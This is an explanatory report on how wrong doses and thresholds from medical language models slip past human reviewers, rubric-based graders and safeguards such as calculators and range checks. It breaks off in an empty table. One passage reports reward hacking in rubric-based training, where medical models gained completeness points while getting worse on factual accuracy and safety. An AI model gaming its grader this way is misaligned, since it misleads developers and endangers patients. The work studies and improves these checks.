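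Elden and Ismail (2015), in *The Importance of Medication Errors Reporting*, used a stronger method. Clinical pharmacists monitored every ward of a 177-bed hospital and reviewed patients' files to find errors the staff had missed. About 45% of the errors had reached the patient. That figure covers all medication errors, not just wrong doses.

### What a second check adds

Hospitals often require a second person to check high-risk drugs. In an independent double check, the second person works out the dose without seeing the first person's result. If each person catches half of all errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 75%.

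Two reviewers who judge a dose by its size tend to make the same mistakes. If both accept anything from 250 to 1,000 mg, both will pass an incorrect dose of 750 mg and reject one of 5,000 mg, so the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. A second check helps with plausible errors only if the second reviewer recomputes the dose or looks it up.

*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double checks lead to fewer errors than single checks. Most of the studies in that review did not define or measure whether the second check was independent, so it remains unclear whether an independent check would help. In the article's own intensive care data, the risk of omitted doses was 30% lower with double checking. That result may not apply to wrong numbers, because a reviewer can spot a missing dose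 as a gap in the chart without judging any number.

Staff also skip the checks. In the opioid simulation, they completed a median of one of the seven steps in the double check, and only 48% checked the dose. *Costs and Cost-Effectiveness of User-Testing of Health Professionals' Guidelines* notes that the NHS recommends a second nurse's check for injected medicines. It treats the benefit as depending on both the probability that a nurse does the check and the probability that the check finds the error. If staff check the dose 48% of the time, more than half of the errors will get through even if every check done is perfect.

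A doctor who reviews a chatbot's answer sees its number before working out their own, so the review is not independent.

### Trust in automated advice

Automation bias is undue trust in automated advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a mammography experiment that found one of the largest effects. Radiologists read breast images alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

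| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Each suggestion was a numbered category for how suspicious the image looked, so the experiment did test a kind of number, though one chosen from a few categories, unlike a dose. Many radiologists went along with the wrong category even though they had the image in front of them and could judge it themselves. Part of the gap may come from correct suggestions improving accuracy, as well as wrong ones reducing it. The AI was also simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real system would mislead anyone.

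Liu and colleagues report another simulated study, with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice left them less accurate than they had been with no advice.

Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictional cases with optional suggestions from GPT-4o. For one group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, about 70% of the participants consulted the model, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect.

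AI explanations may offer beginners little benefit for the risk of being misled. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 111 novice medical students either correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' accuracy, while the correct ones did not significantly improve it.

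Both trials tested diagnosis, not doses or laboratory values. The effect could be larger for numbers, because a doctor can compare a suggested diagnosis with the patient's symptoms but can't tell directly from the patient that a dose should be 500 mg rather than 750 mg. It could also be smaller, because a doctor who is unsure of a dose may be used to looking it up.

Older research bears more directly on prescribing. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease, cites a study in which faulty alerts from prescribing software led to more prescribing errors overall. It also cites one in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heart rhythm in a quarter of cases.

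Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result shows that doctors don't automatically accept a model's advice.

It's also unclear how much it matters that the advice comes from an AI. In a randomised study reported in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice* (2026), internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they thought a specialist or an AI had written them. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary trust in advice that sounds competent. In that case, doctors would overlook a colleague's wrong dose just as easily.

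### What clinicians did with wrong advice in practice

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examines real consultations at 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya between July and September 2024. Clinicians could ask a tool based on GPT-4o to comment on their notes. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations and found harmful recommendations in 115.

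The clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 cases (22%), partly in 42 (37%), and not at all in the other 48. The tool's good advice helped less often, reducing a risk in the clinicians' own notes in only about a fifth of the cases that had one. Follow-up reviews found no adverse outcomes from the harmful advice. The adoption figures are judgements from the records, which don't always show whether a clinician followed the tool or had the same idea independently.

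Most of the 115 harmful responses involved an unsuitable drug or a missed diagnosis. Six involved an incorrect or unsafe dose, too few to show how often clinicians adopt wrong numbers. The clinicians' own first notes contained dosing problems in 61 consultations, about ten times as many, although the tool may have had fewer occasions to state a dose. In one case, the tool prompted a clinician to correct a two-year-old's dose of cetirizine, an allergy drug.

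The tool also misapplied a reference range by flagging an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although that is acceptable at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A clinician there would probably recognise the mistake, but a reviewer in a sea-level city might not, because 95% is close to the lower limit at sea level.

A trial in a children's emergency department offers the best comparison between invented material and plausible substitutions. In *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), doctors reviewed 58 discharge documents drafted by a language model. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added (82%), but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly (27%).

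A wrong expansion of an abbreviation is like a wrong dose in that the model has replaced something in the record with something else that looks normal. An unsupported addition has no counterpart in the record, so a doctor who knows the patient may wonder where it came from. The difference in the trial is large even for such small samples, and supports the idea that reviewers catch inventions more easily than substitutions. But the trial did not test numbers, and a doctor might be more alert to a wrong dose than to a wrong expansion. Reviewers also found no seriously consequential discrepancy in the trial's 117 final records, 59 of which staff had prepared without the model.

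### When the doctor's mistake hides the model's

The argument for human review assumes that the doctor will catch the model's mistakes, or at least won't make the same ones. *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) describes a late-2026 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* which argues that the reasoning errors of clinicians and chatbots add up rather than cancel out.

A doctor could miss a wrong dose because of the same oversight that caused it. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot for a dose of cefepime and forgets that the patient's kidneys have failed. The model answers with the standard dose for healthy kidneys. The doctor, still not thinking about the kidneys, sees a familiar number and accepts it.

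Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets 10% of doses wrong and doctors miss a fifth of those errors at random. Then 2% of all doses are wrong and get through. If half of the errors come from something the doctor forgot to mention, and the doctor misses all of those and a fifth of the rest, the total rises to 6%, with 5% from the forgotten facts and 1% from the other errors. A reviewer who reads the chart afresh would avoid much of this increase, but one who sees only the question and the answer would not.

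Doctors may also have a legal reason not to correct a number. Bettelheim (2026) reports, in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, that researchers found disagreeing with AI could increase a doctor's risk of losing a malpractice suit. A doctor who suspects that 750 mg is too high but isn't sure may decide that overriding the tool is the riskier choice.

### Patients

Patients often don't know what range of doses is plausible. Someone who has never heard of a drug can't tell whether 5 mg or 50 mg is normal, and Kim, Jeong and colleagues note that patients may lack the expertise to verify a model's answers. The form of the medicine can provide some protection. A tenfold error with tablets might mean swallowing ten at once, which most people would question. With a concentrated liquid, the same error might turn 0.5 mL into 5 mL, which looks normal because it is about a teaspoon.

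Long-term patients can be better than their doctors at noticing a wrong dose of a drug they take. A man who has taken 5 mg of warfarin every evening for years will probably question 8 mg because it differs from his own dose. A doctor who sees patients on anything from 1 to 10 mg may not question it, since 8 mg is within that range.

More than half of patients who have just left hospital misunderstand the purpose, dose or frequency of their medicines, according to research cited in *The quality and safety of using generative AI*. A patient who misremembers the doctor's instructions may not notice when a chatbot gives the wrong dose, and may think a correct dose is wrong.

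An explanation may make a wrong number more convincing to people who can't evaluate the explanation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which experienced primary-care physicians resisted incorrect AI advice better than medical students did. Xu, one of the researchers, said that for less experienced users "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence". A parent who reads that a 12 kg child needs 25 mg of paracetamol per kilogram, or 300 mg, can check the multiplication on a phone. The correct arithmetic may reassure the parent, even though the dose should be 15 mg per kilogram.

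In the largest trial with the public, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them to identify possible conditions and decide what to do. The trial did not test doses. Some participants had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the researchers concluded that people were better off with online searches or their own judgement. About half of the mistakes seemed to come from users leaving out important symptoms or other details, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that it had since retired the model in the study and that newer ones make far fewer errors.

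Better models can ask for missing details, but they still depend on the user to supply them correctly. If a parent gives a two-year-old's weight as 26 without saying it is in pounds, a model that assumes kilograms will more than double the dose. A children's pharmacist might notice that 26 kg is heavy for that age, but the parent may miss the error because they may not know what the dose should be.

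## Whether automated graders catch wrong numbers

Developers have even less time to review answers than clinicians do. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests models on 5,000 health conversations with more than 57,000 scoring criteria, and a developer may want to rerun it after every change to a model. Doctors couldn't grade that many answers that often, so developers use an automated grader, a second language model that scores the first one's answers.

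The grader usually works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, and each is worth between −10 and 10 points. A criterion might add 5 points for telling a patient to see a doctor within a day, or deduct 8 for recommending antibiotics for a cold. The grader checks whether the answer meets each criterion, and software adds up the points. These scores vary less than a model's overall rating of an answer, and developers can see where an answer lost points.

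Developers also train models on such scores. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training small Qwen3 models on 4,000 HealthBench conversations, mainly with the larger Qwen3-32B as the grader. In this kind of training, the model writes answers, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If an answer recommending 500 mg and one recommending 5,000 mg get the same score, training does not favor the first.

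Training on rubrics can make accuracy worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that medical models trained this way kept winning on completeness but fell below parity on factual correctness and safety in every run, and that the decline was steeper with weaker graders. About 76% of HealthBench's criteria concern something an answer should contain, and only 22.5% something it should leave out. A model can therefore gain points by saying more, which also gives it more chances to get a number wrong.

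### Planting one error at a time

In September 2026, Farrow and colleagues tested whether rubric scores fall when an answer contains a serious error. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, answered questions from three medical benchmarks. Two other models decided which of 13 error types could fit each answer, and a third inserted one error and left the rest unchanged. To insert a wrong dose, that model could replace at most six tokens. One of the two models that chose the error types then confirmed that the error could affect diagnosis or treatment. A grader then scored the original and altered answers separately, using the same rubric.

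In the researchers' example, an answer with a dose a hundred times too high got a score indistinguishable from the safe answer's. This can happen with any rubric that has no criterion for the dose. If an answer is graded only on whether it recommends a painkiller and lists warning signs, it can get full marks even when the dose is lethal.

On HealthBench, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the original and altered answers the same score in 58% of 1,921 pairs. It scored the original higher in 31% and the altered answer higher in 11%. Ties were more common on the other two benchmarks, at 77% on LiveMedBench and 89% on HealthBench Professional. The newer GPT-5.4 graded HealthBench Professional, but that benchmark has only about two criteria per question, compared with 11 in HealthBench.

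The HealthBench results varied widely by type of error. The second column below comes from the clinical review described earlier, in which two reviewers judged each planted error.

| Planted error | Reviews saying it could change care | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing down an urgent problem | 100% | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% |
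| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31.3% | 56.0% | 12.7% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% |
| Fabricated evidence | 50% | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% |

The 19.9% for wrong doses overstates how many the grader caught, because some score changes are random. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 grade the same pairs again on another day, the outcome changed in 13% of them. A better measure is the margin between the third column and the last, which is 8 percentage points for wrong doses, 4 for wrong thresholds and 3 for fabricated evidence, all too small to rule out chance. For wrong diagnoses, the margin is 19 points.

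The rubrics missed invented studies as often as they missed wrong numbers. This counts against the idea that wrong numbers get past automated checks that would stop an invented fact. The two kinds of error differ in their likely harm. In all 18 reviews of wrong doses and all 18 of wrong thresholds, reviewers judged that the error could change a patient's care, but they split evenly on fabricated evidence. In one case, the altered answer attributed a correct figure for hair transplants to an invented registry of 15,000 patients. A physiotherapist thought this would not change the patient's care, but a doctor thought the patient might be more likely to consent.

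The clinical review covered only nine examples of each type. The reviewers also saw each change highlighted, so their answers show how much an error matters, not whether they would have noticed it.

### What the rubrics leave out

To find out why the scores changed so little, Farrow and colleagues had three models check whether each rubric contained a question-specific criterion relevant to the planted error. The rubric had no such criterion for 72% of wrong doses, 88% of wrong thresholds and 95% of cases of fabricated evidence, compared with 41% of wrong diagnoses and 24% of errors that played down an urgent problem. A physician writing a rubric for a question about chest pain can predict that a good answer will mention emergency care, but would find it much harder to predict every drug, dose and cut-off that a model might bring up.

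Even relevant criteria often failed to catch a wrong dose. The margin was 23 points on the relevant criteria for doses and 28 on those for thresholds, but there were only 50 and 34 of these criteria. For doses, the researchers counted a criterion as relevant if it referred to the drug, so "recommends paracetamol" would qualify even though an answer could meet it with any dose.

More specific rubrics do help, as the same researchers showed with MedHallu, a set of medical questions that each have a correct and a false answer. On the 195 hardest questions they used, GPT-4.1 scored the correct answer higher 77% of the time with a detailed rubric. When the researchers removed the criteria that named specific facts, that share fell to 47%, and ties rose from 4% to 39%. But the model that wrote the detailed rubrics had seen most of the research abstract behind each question, help that someone writing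 a rubric for an ordinary patient's question doesn't have.

A stronger grader did better on wrong doses and diagnoses, but not on wrong thresholds. The researchers regraded a second set of altered HealthBench answers with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026. Its margin was 26 points for wrong doses and 44 for wrong diagnoses, compared with 11 and 18 for GPT-4.1. For wrong thresholds, its margin was 8 points, slightly less than GPT-4.1's 10. The researchers did not test the stronger models released since.

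### Telling the grader what to look for

Rubric writers can't predict every number, but they can add a general criterion that penalises any wrong dose. Farrow and colleagues wrote one such criterion for each type of error and had GPT-4.1 apply them. In a separate experiment, they replaced the rubric with web searches and used only pairs that the original rubrics had scored equally. GPT-4.1 split each answer into about 32 claims, searched Google for each and judged whether the results supported it.

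| Planted error | Caught by a general criterion | Caught by searching | Original claim also flagged in the search test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 31% | 30 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| Wrong threshold | 17% | 22 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Fabricated evidence | 91% | 35 of 35 | 19 of 35 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 27% | 28 of 35 | 14 of 35 |

With the general criteria, GPT-4.1 flagged 91% of the fabricated evidence but less than a third of the wrong doses. However, it seems to have flagged most cited studies whether or not they were real, so the 91% doesn't show that it can tell invented studies from real ones. When the researchers replaced 30 invented studies with real ones published after 2024, it labeled 29 of the real ones fabricated, sometimes on the grounds that 2026 was in the future. It also rejected eight of ten older real studies.

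Checking claims against search results caught far more wrong doses than the general criterion did. But in more than half of the dose pairs, the checker also flagged the original claim. Some of these flags may have been right, because the researchers had not verified the original answers. Perhaps more often, the search results didn't mention the dose, and the researchers had instructed GPT-4.1 to mark a claim as unsupported if the evidence did not address it.

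### Checking actions against a patient's record

Automated graders did much better in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, a November 2026 study by Neda Ghafouri of the University of Central Florida. It concerns AI agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated hospital record system. Ghafouri started with 193 records of tasks done correctly, some by agents and others scripted. From these she made 416 copies, each with one of eight kinds of error. Six open models, all released in 2025, then judged whether each record contained an error.

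The main measure corrects for graders that flag everything. For $n$ pairs of correct and faulty records,

$$\Delta=\frac{b_{10}-b_{01}}{n}$$

where $b_{10}$ counts the pairs in which the grader flagged only the faulty record and $b_{01}$ those in which it flagged only the correct one. A perfect grader scores 1, and one that flags every record scores 0. This is close to the margin used above, so the 8 points for wrong doses on HealthBench correspond to about 0.08.

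When the graders could see everything the agent did, they scored between 0.83 and 0.93 on wrong doses, units, patients and codes. They scored only 0.45 on misreported values, where the agent's reasoning or answer gave a figure that contradicted the patient's record. The next table gives the share of faults each method detected. One of the methods is a rule-based checker, a conventional program that tests, for example, whether a dose is right and whether a reported value matches the record.

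| Fault | Number | Rule-based checker | Average of six graders | Majority of graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Right number, wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Valid code for the wrong test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| All eight kinds | 416 | 71% | 84% | 87% |

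Majority voting made graders worse at detecting misreported values, because a grader that detected the error was often outvoted. Some graders also detected the contradiction but passed the record anyway. In nine of 40 reviewed verdicts that rated a faulty record safe, the grader's explanation included the mismatch between the reported value and the patient's record. A grader may treat such a mismatch as a reporting slip, but a doctor could base the next dose on the wrong value.

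MedGemma 27B, Google's medical version of Gemma 3, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses. No other grader missed any, including the general version of Gemma 3. Nine cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result fits the earlier evidence that medical training can make a small model worse with numbers.

Detection rose to 97% when either the rule-based checker or a majority of the graders could flag a record. The faults they missed must all have been misreported values, because the checker or the graders caught every fault of the other seven kinds. This implies that the combination missed 11 to 14 of the 60 misreported values, or roughly one in five.

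The comparison also favors the checker that scored 97%, because Ghafouri used it to select the correct records, so it could not raise a false alarm on any of them. The graders could, and even a low false-alarm rate matters when errors are rare. If 1% of records were faulty, only a quarter of the best grader's warnings would be correct. If 5% were faulty, 63% of its warnings would be correct.

### Why the two studies point in different directions

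The most important difference is what information the grader had. In the hospital study, graders given only the task and the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct records and could not tell faulty records from correct ones, even when the fault was in the answer itself. When graders also had the hospital system's responses, their score on misreported values rose by 0.64 because they could compare the value in the answer with the one in the system's response. A HealthBench grader is usually closer to the first situation, since it has an answer and a rubric but no drug reference.

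Graders' scores on misreported values fell by 0.18 when they also saw the agent's reasoning. Perhaps the reasoning repeated the wrong value, which made it seem better supported. If so, a confident explanation can mislead a grader much as it can mislead a human reviewer.

The graders also had different tasks. Ghafouri's graders had to decide whether a record contained an error, so any wrong dose was relevant. A rubric grader answers a series of narrower questions, so it could identify a dose as dangerous and still correctly report that the answer meets every criterion.

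The size of the errors probably matters too. Every wrong dose in the hospital study was ten times too high or too low, and all involved potassium or magnesium. In the rubric study, the planted errors had no fixed size and could involve timing as well as amount. One example in the instructions cut a steroid dose from 40 mg to 5 mg, and another shortened a course of blood thinners from three months to three weeks, both of which look like ordinary values. But the hundredfold overdose shows that a grader can miss even a large error if nothing prompts it to check the dose.

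Neither study varied the size of the error while keeping everything else the same. A fair test would plant doses 1.5, 2, 10 and 100 times the correct one in the same answers, with and without a criterion stating the right dose. Until someone does this, the high detection rates for tenfold errors are weak evidence of how often graders catch doses that are 50% too high.

### Asking models to check prescriptions

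Models can also check prescriptions directly, without a rubric. Abu-Farha, Abuzaid and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*, gave four chatbots 60 short descriptions of children and their prescriptions in August 2025. Half contained a single error: 12 had a wrong dose, eight a wrong frequency and ten an unsuitable drug. The chatbots had to say whether there was an error and explain it. These are the results of the first round in English:

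| Chatbot | Errors found, of 30 | Correct prescriptions flagged, of 30 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 29 | 7 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 8 | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 6 | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 11 | 76.7% |

In their discussion, the researchers give a wider range of accuracy, 53.3% to 93.3%, but those are the extremes for groups of only 15 cases. Both came from GPT-5, which got eight of 15 respiratory cases right in Arabic and 14 of 15 neurology cases right in English. Half of the prescriptions were correct, so a chatbot that called every one wrong would have scored 50%.

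The chatbots found most of the errors, including many that a rubric grader might have missed. All four identified, in both languages, that a 14-year-old with Lyme disease should take doxycycline twice a day instead of once. The task was easier than grading a HealthBench answer because each case was a few sentences long and contained at most one error, and the chatbot was prompted to look for it. In the rubric study, o3's answers were typically about 490 tokens long, and graders caught errors less often in longer answers. Abu-Farha and colleagues also cite a study of prescriptions with several errors each, in which accuracy ranged from 16% to 51%, although its models were older.

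The researchers did not report results separately for doses, frequencies and drugs, so their test can't show whether wrong numbers were harder to find than wrong names. The test also did not include any invented drugs.

False alarms were the chatbots' main weakness. In seven of eight attempts, they did not accept a correct four-month treatment for tuberculosis. Some of these false alarms may reflect real disagreement, since a specialist who checked the cases beforehand objected to a dose that the researchers kept. The chatbots were also inconsistent. When retested two weeks later, GPT-5 gave the same result on 52 of the 60 English cases and Gemini on 42.

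A hospital would have far fewer wrong prescriptions than this test did. If 5% of prescriptions contained an error and Copilot performed as it did in English, then out of 1,000 prescriptions it would find about 48 of the 50 errors but also flag about 220 correct prescriptions. A pharmacist would have to look up more than five doses for each real error found.

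## Safeguards and the errors each one stops

Asking a model to check prescriptions is one way to stop a wrong number. Developers can also give the model a calculator or a drug reference, hospitals can limit the doses their software accepts, and pharmacists can review the result. Each of these safeguards misses some errors.

Suppose an 80-year-old man who weighs 60 kg takes levetiracetam, an epilepsy drug that the kidneys remove from the body. His creatinine was 0.8 mg/dL three months ago and is now steady at 2.0. By the Cockcroft–Gault formula, the old result gives a creatinine clearance of 62.5 mL/min and the current one gives 25. US labelling allows up to 1,000 mg twice a day at the first clearance but only 500 mg twice a day at the second. If a model uses the old creatinine and recommends 1,000 mg twice a day, the dose is twice his maximum, but it looks normal because many patients take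 that much.

### Calculators

A medical calculator is a short program with a fixed formula, so the model only has to supply the patient's values. Developers can validate it beforehand on patient cases with known answers. A validated calculator won't omit the factor of 0.85 for women, and it always gives the same result for the same values.

But the calculator can't detect that the creatinine is three months old. Given 0.8, it correctly calculates a clearance of 62.5, but that result is wrong for this patient because his creatinine is no longer 0.8. The mistake may be harder to spot than if the model had estimated the clearance itself, because doctors have good reason to trust a calculator's arithmetic.

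Zhong and colleagues measured how much calculators help. When they trained Qwen3-8B to read each patient note and answer directly, it got 69.46% of the 1,100 MedCalc-Bench questions right. When the same small model only read the values and calculators written by GPT-5.5 did the rest, the score was 86.73%. Wrong answers fell from 336 to 146, and more than half of the remaining errors involved a misread value, which a calculator cannot correct.

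The model read 97.47% of the values correctly, but the 55 calculators need an average of about six values each. If the errors were independent, one patient in seven would have at least one wrong value. Misread values made only 7% of the answers wrong, probably because several errors often fell in the same note and some did not change the result.

A misread value can also change the result without changing the treatment. The HEART score estimates the risk of a serious heart problem in people with chest pain. When the model missed one man's high cholesterol, his score came out as 4 instead of 5, but both scores are in the moderate range. The same mistake in a patient whose true score was 4 would have put them in the low-risk range, and doctors often send low-risk patients home.

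Separating the reading from the calculation makes errors easier to trace. Zhong's system stores the source of each formula, the values it read and the result, so a reviewer can see whether a mistake came from the note or the code. The system took under three seconds per patient on two graphics cards. Zhong's team tested it only on the 55 calculators they had built, not in a clinic.

### Required fields and units

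Software can make the model fill in a form before any calculation. In Zhong's system, the form for each calculator lists every value it needs, the type of value and the units it accepts. The model has to return each measurement as a number and a unit, such as 2.0 and mg/dL. The program can then convert a creatinine of 177 µmol/L to 2.0 mg/dL, and a well-designed program would reject 177 with no unit.

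When the researchers removed both the form and the three worked examples for each calculator, the system's score fell to 79.18% and its wrong answers rose from 146 to 229. Because they removed both together, it isn't clear how much each one helped.

A form can require a unit but can't guarantee that the unit is correct. If the model enters the epilepsy patient's 132 pounds as 132 kg, the form is complete, and even with the current creatinine the calculator returns a clearance of 55, which again allows 1,000 mg twice a day. A rule that rejects impossible values would catch a creatinine of 177 mg/dL but not a weight of 132 kg, which is plausible for a man.

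Forms can also discourage fabricated numbers by letting the model mark a value as missing. Zhong's team told the model to leave a measurement blank if the note didn't support one, and the calculator then reports a missing value instead of using an invented creatinine. For yes-or-no questions, however, the model had to answer "no" if the note didn't mention a risk factor. That assumption is often reasonable, but it treats "the patient doesn't have diabetes" and "nobody wrote down whether the patient has diabetes" as the same. A third option, "not stated", would distinguish the two.

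### A drug reference with the passage shown

With retrieval, the model doesn't have to recall the dose from its training. For the epilepsy patient, software would fetch the table of doses by kidney function from levetiracetam's current label and add it to the model's input. This should prevent most fabricated doses and wrongly recalled thresholds, as well as outdated ones if the publisher keeps the page current. In the MedCalc-Bench audit, supplying the formula raised models' scores by 30 points or more.

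Showing the source passage beside the answer lets a doctor check the dose. The levetiracetam table has five rows, from healthy kidneys to dialysis, and a doctor who sees all five can notice if the model used the wrong one. A link to the whole label is less useful because the doctor still has to find the table.

The passage would not show that the creatinine result was old, though, because the model picked the correct row for a clearance of 62.5. A reader could catch this mistake only if the answer also gave the creatinine value it used and the date of the test.

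Retrieval helped less on a harder task. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models could find 91 prescribing errors in 40 fictional hospital cases. Retrieval improved every model except the best one, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, which found 51% of the errors without retrieval and 49% with it.

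A gap of two points is too small to show that retrieval did harm. The researchers suggest that the software sometimes fetched irrelevant passages, and that models may not follow a passage that conflicts with what they learned in training. The size of the task probably mattered too, since the typical patient had 13 medication orders and the software had to find useful passages about many drugs at once. In the MedCalc-Bench audit, each question needed only one formula, and the researcher supplied the right one.

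### Dose range checks

A dose range check is a software rule that compares an order with set limits for the drug and patient. A soft stop shows a warning that the prescriber can dismiss, while a hard stop blocks the order.

A hospital might block any levetiracetam dose above 1,500 mg, the most the label allows at one time for an adult with healthy kidneys. For the epilepsy patient, whose maximum is 500 mg, this rule would block a dose of 5,000 mg but not one of 1,000 mg, which is still twice his maximum.

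The same rule would also block some correct doses. To stop a prolonged seizure, doctors may give 60 mg per kilogram at once, which is 3,600 mg for a 60 kg adult. If the hospital raises the limit to 4,500 mg to allow for such emergencies, a tenfold error on a 250 mg dose gets through, because 2,500 mg is now under the limit.

Hospitals can reduce this problem by setting separate limits for each use of the drug and each level of kidney function. The epilepsy patient's limit would then be 500 mg. The check will stop an order for 1,000 mg if it calculates his clearance from the latest creatinine in the laboratory's system, but not if it uses the model's incorrect figure of 62.5. Minimum doses matter too, since 50 mg instead of 500 mg could leave him with uncontrolled seizures.

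More detailed limits tend to produce more warnings, and people stop reading the warnings. Ong and colleagues cite research in which physicians ignored or overrode as many as 95% of safety alerts, and a meta-analysis of 68 trials in which decision-support software improved prescribing behaviour by only 4.4%. The 4.4% figure covers many kinds of advice, so a hard stop on an extreme dose may do much better. It seems sensible to use hard stops for doses that are never right and save warnings for the few cases where a doctor needs to reconsider.

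### A second model

A second model can check the first model's answer for mistakes or calculate the dose independently. Independent calculation is probably safer because a wrong number in the first answer can't influence the second. Software can then compare the two doses and send any disagreement to a pharmacist.

The second model needs the patient's record. If it receives only a summary in which the first model wrote "creatinine 0.8", both will arrive at 1,000 mg, and their agreement won't show that the dose is correct. Two models can also give the same outdated dose because it was common in their training text.

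How well models find errors depends heavily on the task. In Ghafouri's simulated hospital records, models and a rule-based checker together caught nearly all the planted faults. In Ong's cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found about half of the errors, and only 35% of the problems it flagged were real. Ong's task was much harder because it required clinical judgement about a dozen drugs at a time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model now.

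### Withholding the dose

A developer can also have the model refuse to give specific doses and send the user to a pharmacist or the drug's label. This stops every kind of wrong dose in the model's answers, but it also removes correct doses, including those that would have fixed a user's mistake. A parent who gets no answer at midnight may guess the dose or ask another chatbot.

Selective refusal would preserve more of the benefit, but only if the model refused in the right cases. GPT-4o's refusals in the *FactNet* test did not correspond to its errors, so models may be unreliable at choosing when to refuse, at least older ones.

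A fixed rule could be more reliable. For example, if the record lacks a weight or a recent creatinine, software could withhold a levetiracetam dose and tell the doctor what is missing. The model could still explain how kidney function affects the dose and show the table from the label. This rule would have stopped the error in the epilepsy patient's case if it had required a creatinine from the past week, because the model would have had to find the current result.

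### Pharmacists working with a model

A pharmacist with the patient's record can catch errors that fixed rules miss, but a model may or may not make the pharmacist better at catching them.

Ong and colleagues tested this with the same 40 cases. Six pharmacists looked for the errors with and without help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Four had two to five years' experience and two had more than ten. An expert panel judged that 29 of the 91 errors could cause serious harm and another 48 could cause moderate harm.

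| Errors identified | Pharmacist alone | Pharmacist with the model |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 46% | 61% |
| Errors that could cause serious harm | About 44% | 66% |
| Wrong dose, frequency or duration | 52% | 43% |

The 44% is a calculation from the researchers' statement that help from the model increased accuracy on serious errors 1.5-fold.

The pharmacists did better with the model on every type of error except dosing, where they did worse. If that result is real, the model helped least with doses, the numbers that most need checking. The researchers suggest that its dosing advice may not have matched local practice. Dosing conventions differ between regions and hospitals, and the model had learned from general text, not a curated drug reference. The researchers also compare the result with studies in which inaccurate AI predictions made radiologists less accurate.

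The study is too small to settle the matter. The overall difference between pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the 15-point gain could be due to chance. The nine-point fall on dosing is even weaker evidence because it comes from a subset of the cases. The dosing category also includes treatments that were too long or too short, so it doesn't measure only wrong doses.

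The pharmacists also used the version of Claude without retrieval, because it had scored slightly higher in the earlier test. A newer model that showed the relevant part of the label might help them check doses better. It might also help if they wrote down the dose they expected before seeing the model's, so that they had their own number to compare it with. That would take longer, but a hospital could limit it to drugs such as digoxin, where a small error can be dangerous.

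Human review will also work less well if the model adds to an already heavy load of alerts. Zhang and colleagues warn that pharmacists who are tired of alerts may approve AI output without much thought. Only 7% of the sources in their review focused mainly on risk, so pharmacy research offers little evidence on how often this happens.

### Combining safeguards

The table's entries are rough judgements of what each safeguard would stop, not measured rates. They are based on how the safeguards work and on the studies above.

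| Safeguard | Extraction error | Unit error | Arithmetic error | Wrong threshold | Fabricated number | Tenfold error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
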